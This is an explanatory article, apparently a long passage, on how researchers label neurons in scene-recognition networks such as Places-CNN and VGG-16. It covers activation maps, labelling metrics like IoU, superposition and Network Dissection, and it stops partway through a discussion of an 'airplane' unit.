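# Scene labels for neurons in vision networks, such as bathroom, bedroom and street

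## What it means to call a neuron a bathroom neuron

An image classifier is a program that scores a photograph for each category on a fixed list, such as bathroom, bedroom or street. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Training on many labelled photographs sets the numbers inside these neurons, and programmers don't choose what each one responds to. To learn how a classifier reaches its answers, researchers therefore try to work out which images each neuron responds to and summarise the result in a short label. In classifiers that recognise places, the label is often the name of a place. For example, researchers call a neuron a bathroom neuron if it responds strongly to pictures of bathrooms.

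Calling a neuron a "bathroom neuron" doesn't specify what in a bathroom it responds to. Bathrooms contain sinks, mirrors, toilets and tiles, and a neuron that responded to any one of these would respond to most bathrooms. A neuron that responds to sinks will also respond to kitchens, and anyone who relies on the label "bathroom" will mispredict its behaviour there.

### From pixels to an activation

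Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, for which the weighted sum is 0.666. The example uses the function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has only negative weights. Its sum for the same inputs is about −3, so its activation is zero.

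Both of these neurons belong to a dense layer, where every neuron receives every output of the layer before it and produces one number per image. A neuron in a convolutional layer has a small block of weights, called a filter, and the network applies it at every position of a grid laid over the image. The output is a map of numbers, called a channel, with high values roughly where the image contains whatever the filter detects. Feucht and Bau mention that researchers disagree over the term "neuron", which some use only for a single position in the map. Studies of scene labels mostly treat the whole channel as one neuron, or "unit". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, for instance, count 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a widely used network. A researcher can reduce a channel to one number per image by taking the map's highest value or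 its average.

The type of layer matters when interpreting a supposed bathroom neuron. A convolutional neuron produces a map of its responses across the picture, which gives some idea of where the response comes from. If the map peaks on the sink in photograph after photograph, the neuron may be responding to sinks. A dense neuron produces only one number for the whole picture, so its output doesn't show which part caused the response.

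### How a neuron gets its label

Researchers usually label a neuron by running a large collection of images through the network, sorting them by the neuron's activation and naming what the top few have in common. In early work, people did the naming; paid crowd workers supplied the tags for *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). Programs now do much of it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes methods that compare a neuron's responses with images people have already annotated, and others in which a language model writes a description from the images that activate the neuron most strongly. In one method, the model can also generate new images or edit existing ones before it chooses a description.

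Looking only at the top of the list can miss that a label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured this problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by adding each neuron's correct label to random extra images until it covered about twice as many images as it should. A score that counts only how many of the activating images match the label did not fall for any neuron, because extra labels can only add matches. For example, "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

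Another limit is the candidate vocabulary, the set of words a method can choose from. Mu and Andreas drew theirs from 1,105 annotated concepts, each a scene, an object, a part of an object or a colour. A method of this kind returns the best available word even when the right word is not on the list.

### Places and ADE20K

Most of the scenes in this research come from two collections of photographs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) assembled one of them, described in *Places*, which has 10,624,928 images in 434 categories of place. They took their list of categories from an earlier project that had looked for words to complete phrases such as "I am in a place". They limited the list to spaces that a human body would fit into, including closets and showers. They downloaded candidate photographs from search engines and paid crowd workers to say whether each one showed the place in question.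 Each image therefore has one label for the whole picture, and the labels don't record whether a given bathroom has a sink. Two subsets are often used as training data: Places205, with about 2.5 million images in 205 categories, and Places365, whose standard version has 1.8 million training images in 365 categories.

Scene words are ambiguous even before they are applied to neurons. In ImageNet, a large image collection organised more around objects than places, "elevator" means an object. In Places, it can mean the elevator's door, its interior or the lobby in front of it, depending on where the photographer stood. The Places team also found 53 pairs of categories that their workers kept confusing, such as pond and lake, or operating room and hospital room, so a neuron that responds to both categories in such a pair hardly has two meanings.

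ADE20K is much smaller and far more detailed. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, had a single expert annotator outline and name every object in about 25,000 photographs, along with many of the objects' parts. The average image contains 10.5 different classes of object, and the dataset has 2,693 classes of object or background material and 476 classes of part. Researchers can use the outlines to check whether a neuron's response falls on the sink or is spread across the room. They often train a network on Places, which has plenty of images, and then use ADE20K to look for the meanings of its neurons, as Mu and Andreas do.

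The annotations are imperfect. When the annotator relabeled 61 of the images six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The rest divided almost evenly among edges drawn differently, objects named differently and objects marked in only one of the two rounds. An image may therefore contain a sink that its annotation omits, and a neuron's correct response to that sink will look like an error.

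### Five things the label may stand for

If the images that activate a neuron most strongly all show bathrooms, the neuron may be responding to the whole scene, meaning the combination of layout, surfaces and fittings that lets a person recognise a bathroom at a glance. In that case, it should still respond to a bathroom when the sink is out of frame, and should not respond to a sink on display in a shop.

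A neuron labelled "bathroom" may respond to one typical object rather than to the whole scene. This is hard to tell when the object is a toilet, because toilets rarely appear outside bathrooms, so the labels "toilet" and "bathroom" fit nearly the same photographs. Only unusual photographs, such as one of a toilet left on a pavement, would separate the two labels.

A bathroom neuron may need a combination of objects, such as a sink with a mirror above it, and respond little to either alone. Most people would call a room with a sink, a mirror, a bathtub and tiles a bathroom, so the more of these objects the neuron needs, the less it matters whether we say it detects the objects or the scene. A researcher can test whether the neuron still responds when one particular object is removed.

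A neuron labeled "bathroom" may respond to an object that is common in several kinds of scene, such as a sink. A sink neuron has a single meaning, and "bathroom" names only one of the places where sinks are found. Kitchens may be missing from the neuron's top images because, for instance, bathroom photographs tend to show the sink closer up.

Finally, "bathroom" may be only one of a neuron's several unrelated meanings. The others may appear further down the list of images ranked by how strongly they activate the neuron, or the person labeling it may have overlooked them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron with several unrelated meanings in InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier. The images that activate it most strongly are a mixture of dog noses and metal poles, with perhaps some boats.

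### Polysemanticity and superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to several unrelated features, where a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. A neuron that responds to sinks is not polysemantic in this strict sense, even if many kinds of room activate it.

Some papers define polysemanticity more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a formal definition that requires two "distinct" concepts that both produce high activations. Changing those activations must also change the model's behaviour towards both concepts. Bathrooms and kitchens are distinct concepts, so a sink neuron could count as polysemantic under this definition, although the surrounding text describes concepts that people see as unrelated.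 *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which deals with text, treats polysemanticity as several concepts per feature. Its method sorts strongly activating passages into groups, and the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance. The method will return that many groups whether or not the groups have something in common, so the grouping alone is no evidence of unrelated meanings.

One proposed cause of neurons with several unrelated meanings is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The outputs of a layer with *n* neurons can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If every feature has its own axis, each neuron has one meaning and the layer can represent only *n* features. But features can also lie along directions that combine several axes. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at exact right angles to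 one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature produces a faint signal for others, which is called interference. If each feature is rare, two seldom occur together, and a function such as ReLU can remove the faint signals.

Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to represent five features of differing importance in only two dimensions. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times out of five, it represented four. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In such an arrangement, each neuron helps represent several features, so it appears to have several meanings. Later layers can still separate these meanings. Black and colleagues imagine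 one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a later neuron can combine their signals to detect a car.

How far this applies to full-sized networks is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and four years later Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition, and some neurons that look polysemantic need neither explanation.

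### An invented sink neuron

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 show bathrooms (90 with a sink), 100 show kitchens (80 with a sink) and 800 show other places (20 with a sink). A neuron activates on exactly the 190 images that contain a sink. A researcher who does not know this wants to score some possible labels for the neuron.

A label's target images are those that show what it names, and all others are non-target images. The hit rate is the share of target images that activate the neuron, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-target images that do. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) applies both measures to a real scene classifier. Precision is the share of activating images that show what the label names. Intersection over union, or IoU, combines the two kinds of error by dividing the number of images that both activate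 the neuron and match the label by the number that do either or both. For "bathroom", 90 images do both, and the 100 bathrooms plus the 100 sinks in other places make 200 that do either or both, so the IoU is 90/200, or 0.45.

| Label | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathroom | 90/100 = 0.90 | 100/900 = 0.11 | 90/190 = 0.47 | 90/200 = 0.45 |
| kitchen | 80/100 = 0.80 | 110/900 = 0.12 | 80/190 = 0.42 | 80/210 = 0.38 |
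| bathroom OR kitchen | 170/200 = 0.85 | 20/800 = 0.03 | 170/190 = 0.89 | 170/220 = 0.77 |
| sink | 190/190 = 1.00 | 0/810 = 0.00 | 190/190 = 1.00 | 190/190 = 1.00 |

(A warning about names: Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the neuron, so what they call recall is precision here, and what they call precision is the hit rate.)

The hit rate makes "bathroom" look like a better label than it is. Nine in ten bathrooms activate the neuron, but more than half of the images that activate it are not bathrooms. Simple accuracy would be even more misleading. Most images contain no sink, so a label that matched no image would agree with the neuron on 810 of the 1,000. IoU avoids this problem because it ignores images that neither activate the neuron nor match the label. But it depends on the choice of test images. Removing the kitchens raises the IoU of "bathroom" from 0.45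 to 90/120, or 0.75, even though the neuron is the same.

If "sink" were missing from the candidate vocabulary, "bathroom OR kitchen" would have the highest IoU of the remaining labels in the table, and its score of 0.77 seems a good fit. A reader may well conclude that the neuron is polysemantic, when in fact the vocabulary lacked a word. Mu and Andreas report a real case. The best short formula for one of their neurons was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but after inspecting the images they judged that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which their annotations had no term. The same doubt applies even to the field's standard examples. *Beyond Top Activations* illustrates labels for polysemantic neurons with "cat OR dog", while Oikarinen and colleagues use a neuron that activates on cats and dogs as their example of a neuron with one meaning, "pet".

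In the invented data, "sink" and "bathroom OR kitchen" make different predictions for only 50 of the 1,000 images: the 30 bathrooms and kitchens without a sink, and the 20 sinks in other places. A neuron that responded to bathrooms and kitchens as places would activate on those 30 and not on those 20. If the test set contains no such images, the two labels score the same, and a researcher has to tell them apart by checking which part of the image the neuron responds to or by editing the image.

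## Places-CNN and the objects it learned from scene names

In December 2014, Bolei Zhou and four colleagues at MIT released *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They had trained a convolutional neural network (CNN) only on photographs labeled with place names, and found that many of its neurons responded to beds, lamps, people and other things in those places. The paper introduced the idea that a scene classifier contains detectors for objects that different scenes share. The network is small and old by current standards, so its figures are weak evidence about today's classifiers.

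### One design, two sets of training images

The study compares two networks with the same 2012 design, usually called AlexNet. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 object categories, and Places-CNN on about 2.4 million images in the 205 scene categories of Places205. Both were trained from scratch, so differences between them should come mainly from the training images and their labels. ImageNet-CNN's top prediction was the right object category for 57.4% of test images, and Places-CNN's was the right scene for 50.0%. According to the May 2015 MIT News article *Object recognition for free*, people label only about 80% of scenes correctly, because they disagree about what to call a place.

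The researchers ran both networks on the same 200,000 photographs, about half from ImageNet and half from SUN, an older collection of scenes. For each layer of each network, they picked out the 100 images with the highest total activation. The mix was similar in an early layer, where 55 of the 100 images came from ImageNet for ImageNet-CNN and 47 for Places-CNN. The networks were more specialised in the last layer before the category scores, where the numbers were 78 and 24.

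A layer can respond more strongly to photographs of scenes without containing neurons for whole scenes, although an early visualization of Places-CNN suggested that it had such neurons. In *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) averaged, pixel by pixel, the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly. The averages for ImageNet-CNN looked like object-shaped blobs, while more of those for Places-CNN looked like landscapes. But an average of whole photographs mixes what a unit responds to with what usually surrounds it. A unit that responded only to boats would produce an average with water at the bottom and sky at the top.

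### Removing pieces until the classifier fails

The later paper's first procedure tests which parts of a photograph Places-CNN needs to name the scene. The researchers divide a correctly classified photograph into segments. At each step, they remove the segment whose loss lowers the score for the correct scene the least, and they stop when the network gets the scene wrong. The minimal image is what remained just before the last removal.

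One method used a program to cut the photograph into segments along its edges and regions. The other used the outlines that human annotators had drawn around objects in the SUN dataset, which made it possible to count the objects that remained.

| Scene | Objects left in the minimal images |
|---|---|
| bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |
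| amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |

The network relies far more on beds than on walls to recognise a bedroom, though in 13% of cases it still recognised the bedroom with no bed in the minimal image. However, the counts are biased towards objects. Every removable piece was a named object, so the pieces that remained were named objects too, and the table could not have shown whether the network relied on the layout of the room. The program's segments don't have this limitation, but the paper gives only examples for them, not counts. Those examples also suggest that beds matter, since the region of the bed usually survives in bedrooms.

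Removing an object also means filling its place with something else, and the network may respond to the filling. Newer techniques still have this problem. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) uses generative models to paint objects out of photographs, and warns that the painted region reflects the tendencies of the model that filled it. Its main results held when a second, very different model did the painting.

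The procedure tests the network as a whole. It shows that the answer "bedroom" depends heavily on the bed, but a network could depend on beds without having any single neuron that detects them.

### Locating what drives a unit

The second procedure finds a unit's receptive field, the area of an image that affects its response. The researchers took the images that activated the unit most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels. Neighbouring spots were three pixels apart. They ran all the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. A large change meant that the unit depended on what the patch covered. The researchers combined the changes into a map for each image, centred each map on the position where the unit had responded most strongly, and averaged the maps to get the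 receptive field.

The study focused on pool5, the output of the fifth and last convolutional layer after a step that shrinks each unit's map to a 6-by-6 grid. Pool5 has 256 units. The network's wiring lets each position in pool5 depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured squares averaged 72 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of about 20. About 5,000 patches at three-pixel intervals imply an image roughly 220 pixels wide. The typical unit therefore depended on about a tenth of the picture, which is about right for a lamp or a bed but small for a room.

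The measurement is worse at finding units that draw on the whole scene. If a unit added up weak evidence from across the image, covering any one small patch would hardly change its activation, and the map would show only the few spots that mattered slightly more than the rest. A small receptive field is good evidence that a unit responds to something local when covering that area nearly eliminates the response. The paper reports the sizes of the fields but not how much of the activation they account for.

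### Naming what the top segments share

For the third procedure, the researchers cut each unit's strongest images down to the part that activated it. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at the top 60 segments for a unit, named the common theme in their own words, and marked the segments that didn't fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. The researchers included three images that did not activate the unit, and workers could not submit an answer unless they rejected them.

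The paper defines a unit's precision as the share of the 60 segments that fit the theme. This is narrower than precision over all the images that activate the unit, because it leaves out all weaker activations. The worker also chose the theme after seeing the segments, so the same segments determined both the name and its score.

Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, meaning that more than 45 of the 60 segments fitted the unit's name. In pool5, a unit named "legs" scored 96%, one named "ocean" 93% and one named "lamps" 84%. "Pool table", at 70%, and "shrubs", at 54%, fell below the 75% threshold. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined whether any unit in networks trained on objects or scenes should be called an object detector.

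Among the units that passed, simple elements and colours dominated the early layers of both networks, and objects and scenes became common in the later ones. ImageNet-CNN had more units for parts of objects, while Places-CNN had more for whole objects, even though its training labels were names of places.

### Which objects the network learned

In pool5 of Places-CNN, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. In total, 141 units detected an object and 115 did not. Georgia Tech course slides about *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* give slightly different totals, with 151 object units for Places-CNN and 59 for ImageNet-CNN. On either count, training on scenes produced more than twice as many object units as training on ImageNet. *Network Dissection* (2017), which labels units with a program instead of crowd workers, later found a similar pattern. Among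 AlexNet networks trained on different data, the one trained on Places had the most distinct detectors.

The count of object detectors uses a broad definition of an object. The researchers matched the workers' tags by hand to the categories that SUN's annotators had outlined, which include grass, sky, river, cemetery and street. A unit that someone else might have called a street neuron, and filed under scenes, therefore counts as an object detector here. The network also received labels for some objects, because Places205 has scene categories called lighthouse, windmill, water tower, phone booth and iceberg, and pool5 has units for all five. The surprising detectors are those for things like beds, lamps and people, which are not categories of place.

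To check whether the units detected their objects, the researchers compared the areas that activated them with SUN's outlines. The overlap in pixels (IoU) was 24.6% for the bed unit and 14.6% for the building unit shown. Overlap is low for a unit that responds only to the headboard, so the paper also gives average precision, which summarises precision across all activation thresholds. Average precision was 81.1% for beds and 47.2% for buildings, but only 12.7% for wardrobes. The researchers took the results as strong evidence that many units detect the objects they are named after, which seems fair for beds but rather optimistic for wardrobes.

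The network may have learned these objects rather than others because they appear most often in its training images. In 8,220 annotated SUN images from the same 205 categories, the researchers found a correlation of 0.54 between how often an object appears and the number of pool5 units for that object.

Another possibility is that Places-CNN learns the objects that best tell scenes apart. To test this, the researchers measured how well each object alone could classify scenes, then counted the scene categories for which it was the most informative object. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object. In separate straight-line fits, frequency would account for about 29% of the variation in unit numbers and informativeness for about 71%, which are the squares of their correlations.

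Walls are the most frequent object in SUN, yet fewer units detect walls than detect buildings, trees or grass. If 95% of bedrooms and 95% of kitchens have a visible wall, seeing a wall doesn't help distinguish the two rooms. If 95% of bedrooms but only 1% of kitchens contain a bed, seeing a bed multiplies the odds of "bedroom" over "kitchen" by 95.

The correlations come from one trained network. MIT News reported that the team was retraining it from scratch to see whether the same objects would emerge again. The two explanations also overlap, because some objects are both common and informative.

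### Why a useful detector responds in several scenes

The informativeness count also helps explain why so many neurons respond to more than one kind of place. An object's count is the number of categories for which it is the best clue, so an object with a high count has to be common in many categories. The objects with the most units are therefore likely to be found in many categories. A building can be the best clue to several outdoor scenes because it separates them from forests and bedrooms, even though it cannot separate them from one another.

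Other units can make the finer distinctions. For example, an invented classifier might add up points for each scene. A sink gives one point to "bathroom" and one to "kitchen", a toilet gives two to "bathroom", and a stove gives two to "kitchen". A photograph with a sink and a stove then scores three for "kitchen", one for "bathroom" and none for "bedroom". The sink puts two rooms ahead of all the others, and the stove separates those two. Places-CNN adds on the same principle, but over three further layers with many more units.

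Sharing detectors between scenes also means that fewer are needed and each can learn from more images. If every scene had its own detector, the network would need 205 of them, and each would have to learn from its own category's 5,000 to 15,000 training images. A sink detector can learn from both bathrooms and kitchens. Eight perfect yes-or-no detectors have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of answers, enough in principle to give each of the 205 categories its own. A practical classifier needs far more than eight, because real objects don't separate scenes this neatly.

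A pool5 unit that detects an object responds to it in several scenes because the unit depends mostly on a small part of the picture. If a sink and its immediate surroundings look the same in a kitchen as in a bathroom, the unit cannot respond to one sink and ignore the other.

Objects of the same kind often look different from one another. Each of the six lamp units responded to a particular type of lamp, and the nine person units differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. Similarly, a unit could respond to washbasins under mirrors but hardly at all to steel kitchen sinks, and nearly all the images that activated it most would then be of bathrooms.

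Objects can explain only part of scene recognition. *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (2019) notes that some scene categories have similar objects in similar distributions, which blurs the boundaries between them. A network that separates such categories must be using more than a list of objects, perhaps their arrangement, their materials or the shape of the space.

### Where whole-scene responses could still hide

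The workers could answer "scene", and some did, so the form did not predetermine the finding that the units detect objects. But they saw only segments of the photographs. A segment a tenth the size of the photograph seldom looks like a kitchen, so workers shown sixty pieces of worktop will answer "worktop", even if the unit that selected them responds to the layout of kitchens. The averaged photographs had the opposite bias, since they included the surroundings whether or not the unit responded to them.

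Workers did not assign units to levels very reliably either. The worker who named a unit "dinner table" called it a scene, while the one who named a unit "pool table" called it an object. This probably doesn't reflect a difference between the two units.

The study also stopped at pool5, so the workers named no units in the two dense layers that follow it. Each of those layers has 4,096 units, and every unit receives information from the entire image. If Places-CNN has neurons for bathrooms as such, those layers are the natural place to look for them.

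The other 115 units in pool5 detected no object. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* suggests that the network had not finished learning, or that these units represent scenes through textures or parts. It also cannot rule out other codes working alongside the objects. Antonio Torralba, the senior author, told MIT News that some of the units might detect objects badly and others might detect pieces that people have no name for. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who was not involved in the work, found that last possibility the most exciting, because training a network on existing names might reveal visual elements that have no name.

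The units may well be detecting textures. When MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, later used a program to label the last convolutional layer of a Places-trained network, the program gave texture names, such as "grid" or "chequered", to 36 of the 99 units that passed its threshold, and scene names to only five. But a texture label can depend on whether a person or a program chooses it. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (Zhou, 2018) shows a unit from another layer of such a network that people called "windows" and the program called "chequered".

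## The VGG-16 place classifier and pixel-based labels

Paying people to name units is slow, so in 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and three colleagues at MIT published *Network Dissection*, which uses a program to name them. It compares the parts of photographs that activate a unit with areas people have already marked as a sink, a wall or a street, and picks the name whose areas overlap best. In 2020, Bau, Zhou and others used a revised version on VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense ones. They also switched units off to see which scenes the network could no longer recognise.

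### How the program chooses a label

The program needs annotated photographs, so the researchers merged several annotated collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden. All its scene names come from ADE20K, and its objects come from ADE20K and Pascal-Context. Other collections supplied materials, textures and more object parts, and software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, Broden has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. These include 584 objects, which appear in an average of 491 images each, and 468 scenes, which appear in an average of only 38.

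For each unit, the program takes five steps:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's map of activations.
2. It finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the maps. This value is the unit's threshold.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the annotations, filling in values smoothly between neighbouring positions, and marks as active every pixel that reaches the threshold.
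4. For each concept, it calculates the IoU in pixels between the unit's active area and the area labelled with the concept, adding up the counts over the whole dataset.
5. It gives the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. The researchers found that moving it changed how many units received labels but not how the networks ranked against one another. A unit may pass for several concepts, but the program keeps only the best one, so a unit with two unrelated meanings still gets a single label. (Later methods allow formulas of several concepts.)

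The method also needs a spatial activation map, so it cannot label units in the dense layers, where a neuron for the bathroom scene as a whole seems most likely.

### The highest score a label can get

Suppose that a unit is active on a share *q* of all positions and a concept covers a share *c*. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two shares, and the area covered by either or both cannot be smaller than the larger. Therefore

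IoU ≤ min(*q*, *c*) / max(*q*, *c*).

A unit reaches this ceiling only if its active area lies entirely inside the concept's area or entirely covers it. In Network Dissection, *q* is about 0.5% for every unit, so the ceiling depends on how much of the dataset the concept covers. A concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of positions can never pass the cut-off of 0.04, because 0.5/12.5 and 0.02/0.5 both equal 0.04.

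Colours show the effect clearly. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. With 0.5% of positions counted as active, that colour can score at most about 0.055. With 4%, it could score up to 0.44. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tried thresholds over roughly this range. As they loosened the threshold, more units received the names of colours and textures. A unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both relabelled "brown". They chose 0.5% because it brings out what is specific to each unit, but the choice also determines which kinds of concept can score well.

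Scene labels cover many pixels because a label such as "bathroom" applies to every pixel of a bathroom photograph, including the floor and the ceiling. In a hypothetical dataset, bathroom photographs make up 2% of the dataset. Sinks cover 0.5% of all pixels, and half of those pixels are in bathroom photographs. One unit is active on exactly the pixels that show sinks.

| Label | Overlap | Either or both | IoU |
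|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.00 |
| bathroom | 0.25% | 0.5% + 2% − 0.25% = 2.25% | 0.11 |

Both labels pass the cut-off, and "sink" scores much higher. But if nobody had outlined the sinks, "bathroom" would become the unit's label unless some other concept scored higher. The score of 0.11 would not look suspicious, since even a unit that was active only in bathrooms could score at most 0.5/2, or 0.25.

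The choice between scene names can also be arbitrary. If the other half of the sink area lies in kitchens, and kitchens make up 3% of the dataset, "kitchen" scores 0.25/3.25, or 0.08. The unit responds to sinks equally in both rooms, yet it gets the label "bathroom" because the dataset has fewer bathrooms than kitchens.

Whole-image labels can also cause the program to miss a real scene unit. With 468 scenes, the average scene covers about 0.2% of the images that have a scene name. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the total image area might respond reliably to one such scene but cover only a tenth of each photograph of it, with the rest of its activity spread over other scenes. Its IoU for the scene would be about 0.03, so the program would reject the label. Units in the last convolutional layer of Places-CNN depended on roughly a tenth of the picture.

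### Images with only some of the labels

None of Broden's sources labels everything. A close-up from the texture collection may have a texture name but no object outlines, so it would be unfair to count a sink unit's response to it as a mistake. The program therefore calculates each concept's IoU only on images with at least one label in that concept's category. For example, it scores "bathroom" on images with a scene name and "sink" on images with at least one labelled object.

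This rule applies to whole categories rather than individual concepts. If only one of the two object collections has a label for some object, images from the other collection still count, and the program treats any examples of that object in them as something else. The same happens when an annotator overlooks an object. Both errors lower the score for the object's label.

Under this rule, the program also directly compares scores for "sink" and "bathroom" that come from different sets of images. The threshold makes a unit active on 0.5% of positions in Broden as a whole, but the unit may be active on a larger share of positions in the scene photographs and a smaller share in the textures. In the formula for the ceiling, *q* and *c* are shares of the images the program counts for that concept.

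Some words name both a scene and an object. *Network Dissection* shows a unit in a Places-trained AlexNet with the label "mountain (scene)", while the researchers' slides show two units in another Places-trained AlexNet with the label "mountain (object)". The labels may differ only because whole photographs of mountains matched the first unit better, and outlines of mountains the other two. The word "scene" therefore doesn't establish that the first unit responds to the whole view.

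### How many units got scene and object names

Crowd workers checked the labels for an AlexNet trained on Places205. They looked at 15 images with a unit's most active areas highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of those areas. For 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, workers accepted a description that other people had written. Zhou and colleagues divide these into 114 object units, 21 scene units and 59 units for parts, materials, textures and colours.

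Workers accepted 75% of the program's labels for the object units and 86% for the scene units. They accepted 90% and 81%, respectively, of the descriptions written by people. There were only 21 scene units, so the program's lead on them is a single unit. The vote also can't show whether a unit responds to a scene or to an object in it, since a worker could reasonably accept "bathroom" if all 15 highlighted areas were sinks in bathrooms.

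The 194 units probably include many that the program would leave unlabelled. In the MIT count described in the previous section, only 99 units in a Places-trained network passed the cut-off, and five of them had scene names.

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba compare object labels in networks trained on objects and networks trained on places. The networks include ResNet, which is much deeper than AlexNet. All counts are for the last convolutional layer.

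| Network | Training images | Units with an object label | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Training on places produced a wider range of object labels in both AlexNet and ResNet, but more object units only in AlexNet. The most frequent label in the ImageNet networks was "dog". In the Places networks it was "water" for AlexNet and "airplane" for ResNet. The papers chart the number of scene labels in networks trained on objects but don't give the exact numbers.

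*Network Dissection* also reports three more AlexNets trained on Places205 from different random starting values. They had similar numbers of labelled units and of distinct labels, so the pattern does not depend on one particular training run.

Testing 1,197 concepts on every unit will produce some matches by chance. To see how many, the researchers replaced the 256 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contain the same information, but the number of different labels fell by 80%. The labels therefore depend on how the information is divided among units. However, the network classified scenes almost as well without that division. When the researchers retrained the later layers on the mixtures, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for the original units.

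One of the random mixtures seemed to detect heads when the researchers looked only at its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the network's own head unit. But the unit with the highest IoU for a concept may still detect it poorly. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* examined the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks, including a VGG-16 trained on Places365, and none reached the 75% precision that the Places-CNN study required.

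### VGG-16 and a vocabulary without scenes

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 trained on Places365. It classified 53.3% of test images correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. They focused on its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, which has 512 units. Each unit's activation map is a 14-by-14 grid, so each position corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square in the image.

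The labelling differed from the 2017 version in three ways. The threshold marked the top 1% of positions as active instead of the top 0.5%. The outlines came from a segmentation model, a second neural network that marks which pixels show which things, so the researchers could use unannotated photographs. The vocabulary of 1,825 concepts consisted of objects, parts, materials and colours, with no scene names.

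No unit in this study could therefore receive the label "bathroom" or "ski resort", whatever it responded to, so a unit that detected a scene would have received another label or none. Suppose bathroom photographs make up 2% of a dataset, and a unit is active on half the area of each one and nowhere else. The unit is then active on 1% of all positions. If toilets cover 0.2% of positions and always fall within the active half, "toilet" has an IoU of 0.2/1, or 0.20, well above the cut-off. If "bathroom" were in the vocabulary, it would have an IoU of 1/2, or 0.50, with the same unit.

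The program matched units in conv5_3 to 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours, again ignoring any IoU below 4%. Two layers earlier, it found only 28 object classes but 25 parts. The crowd workers' results for Places-CNN also showed more objects towards the end of the network. The program had no scene names, so it could not count scene units.

The segmentation model also makes mistakes, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. If it tends to miss small sinks, a unit that detects sinks well will get a low score for "sink".

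### The airplane unit

Unit 150 in conv5_3 got the label "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. Places365 has five aviation-related scenes (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs of them don't always contain an airplane, and "airplane" was not one of the network's training labels.

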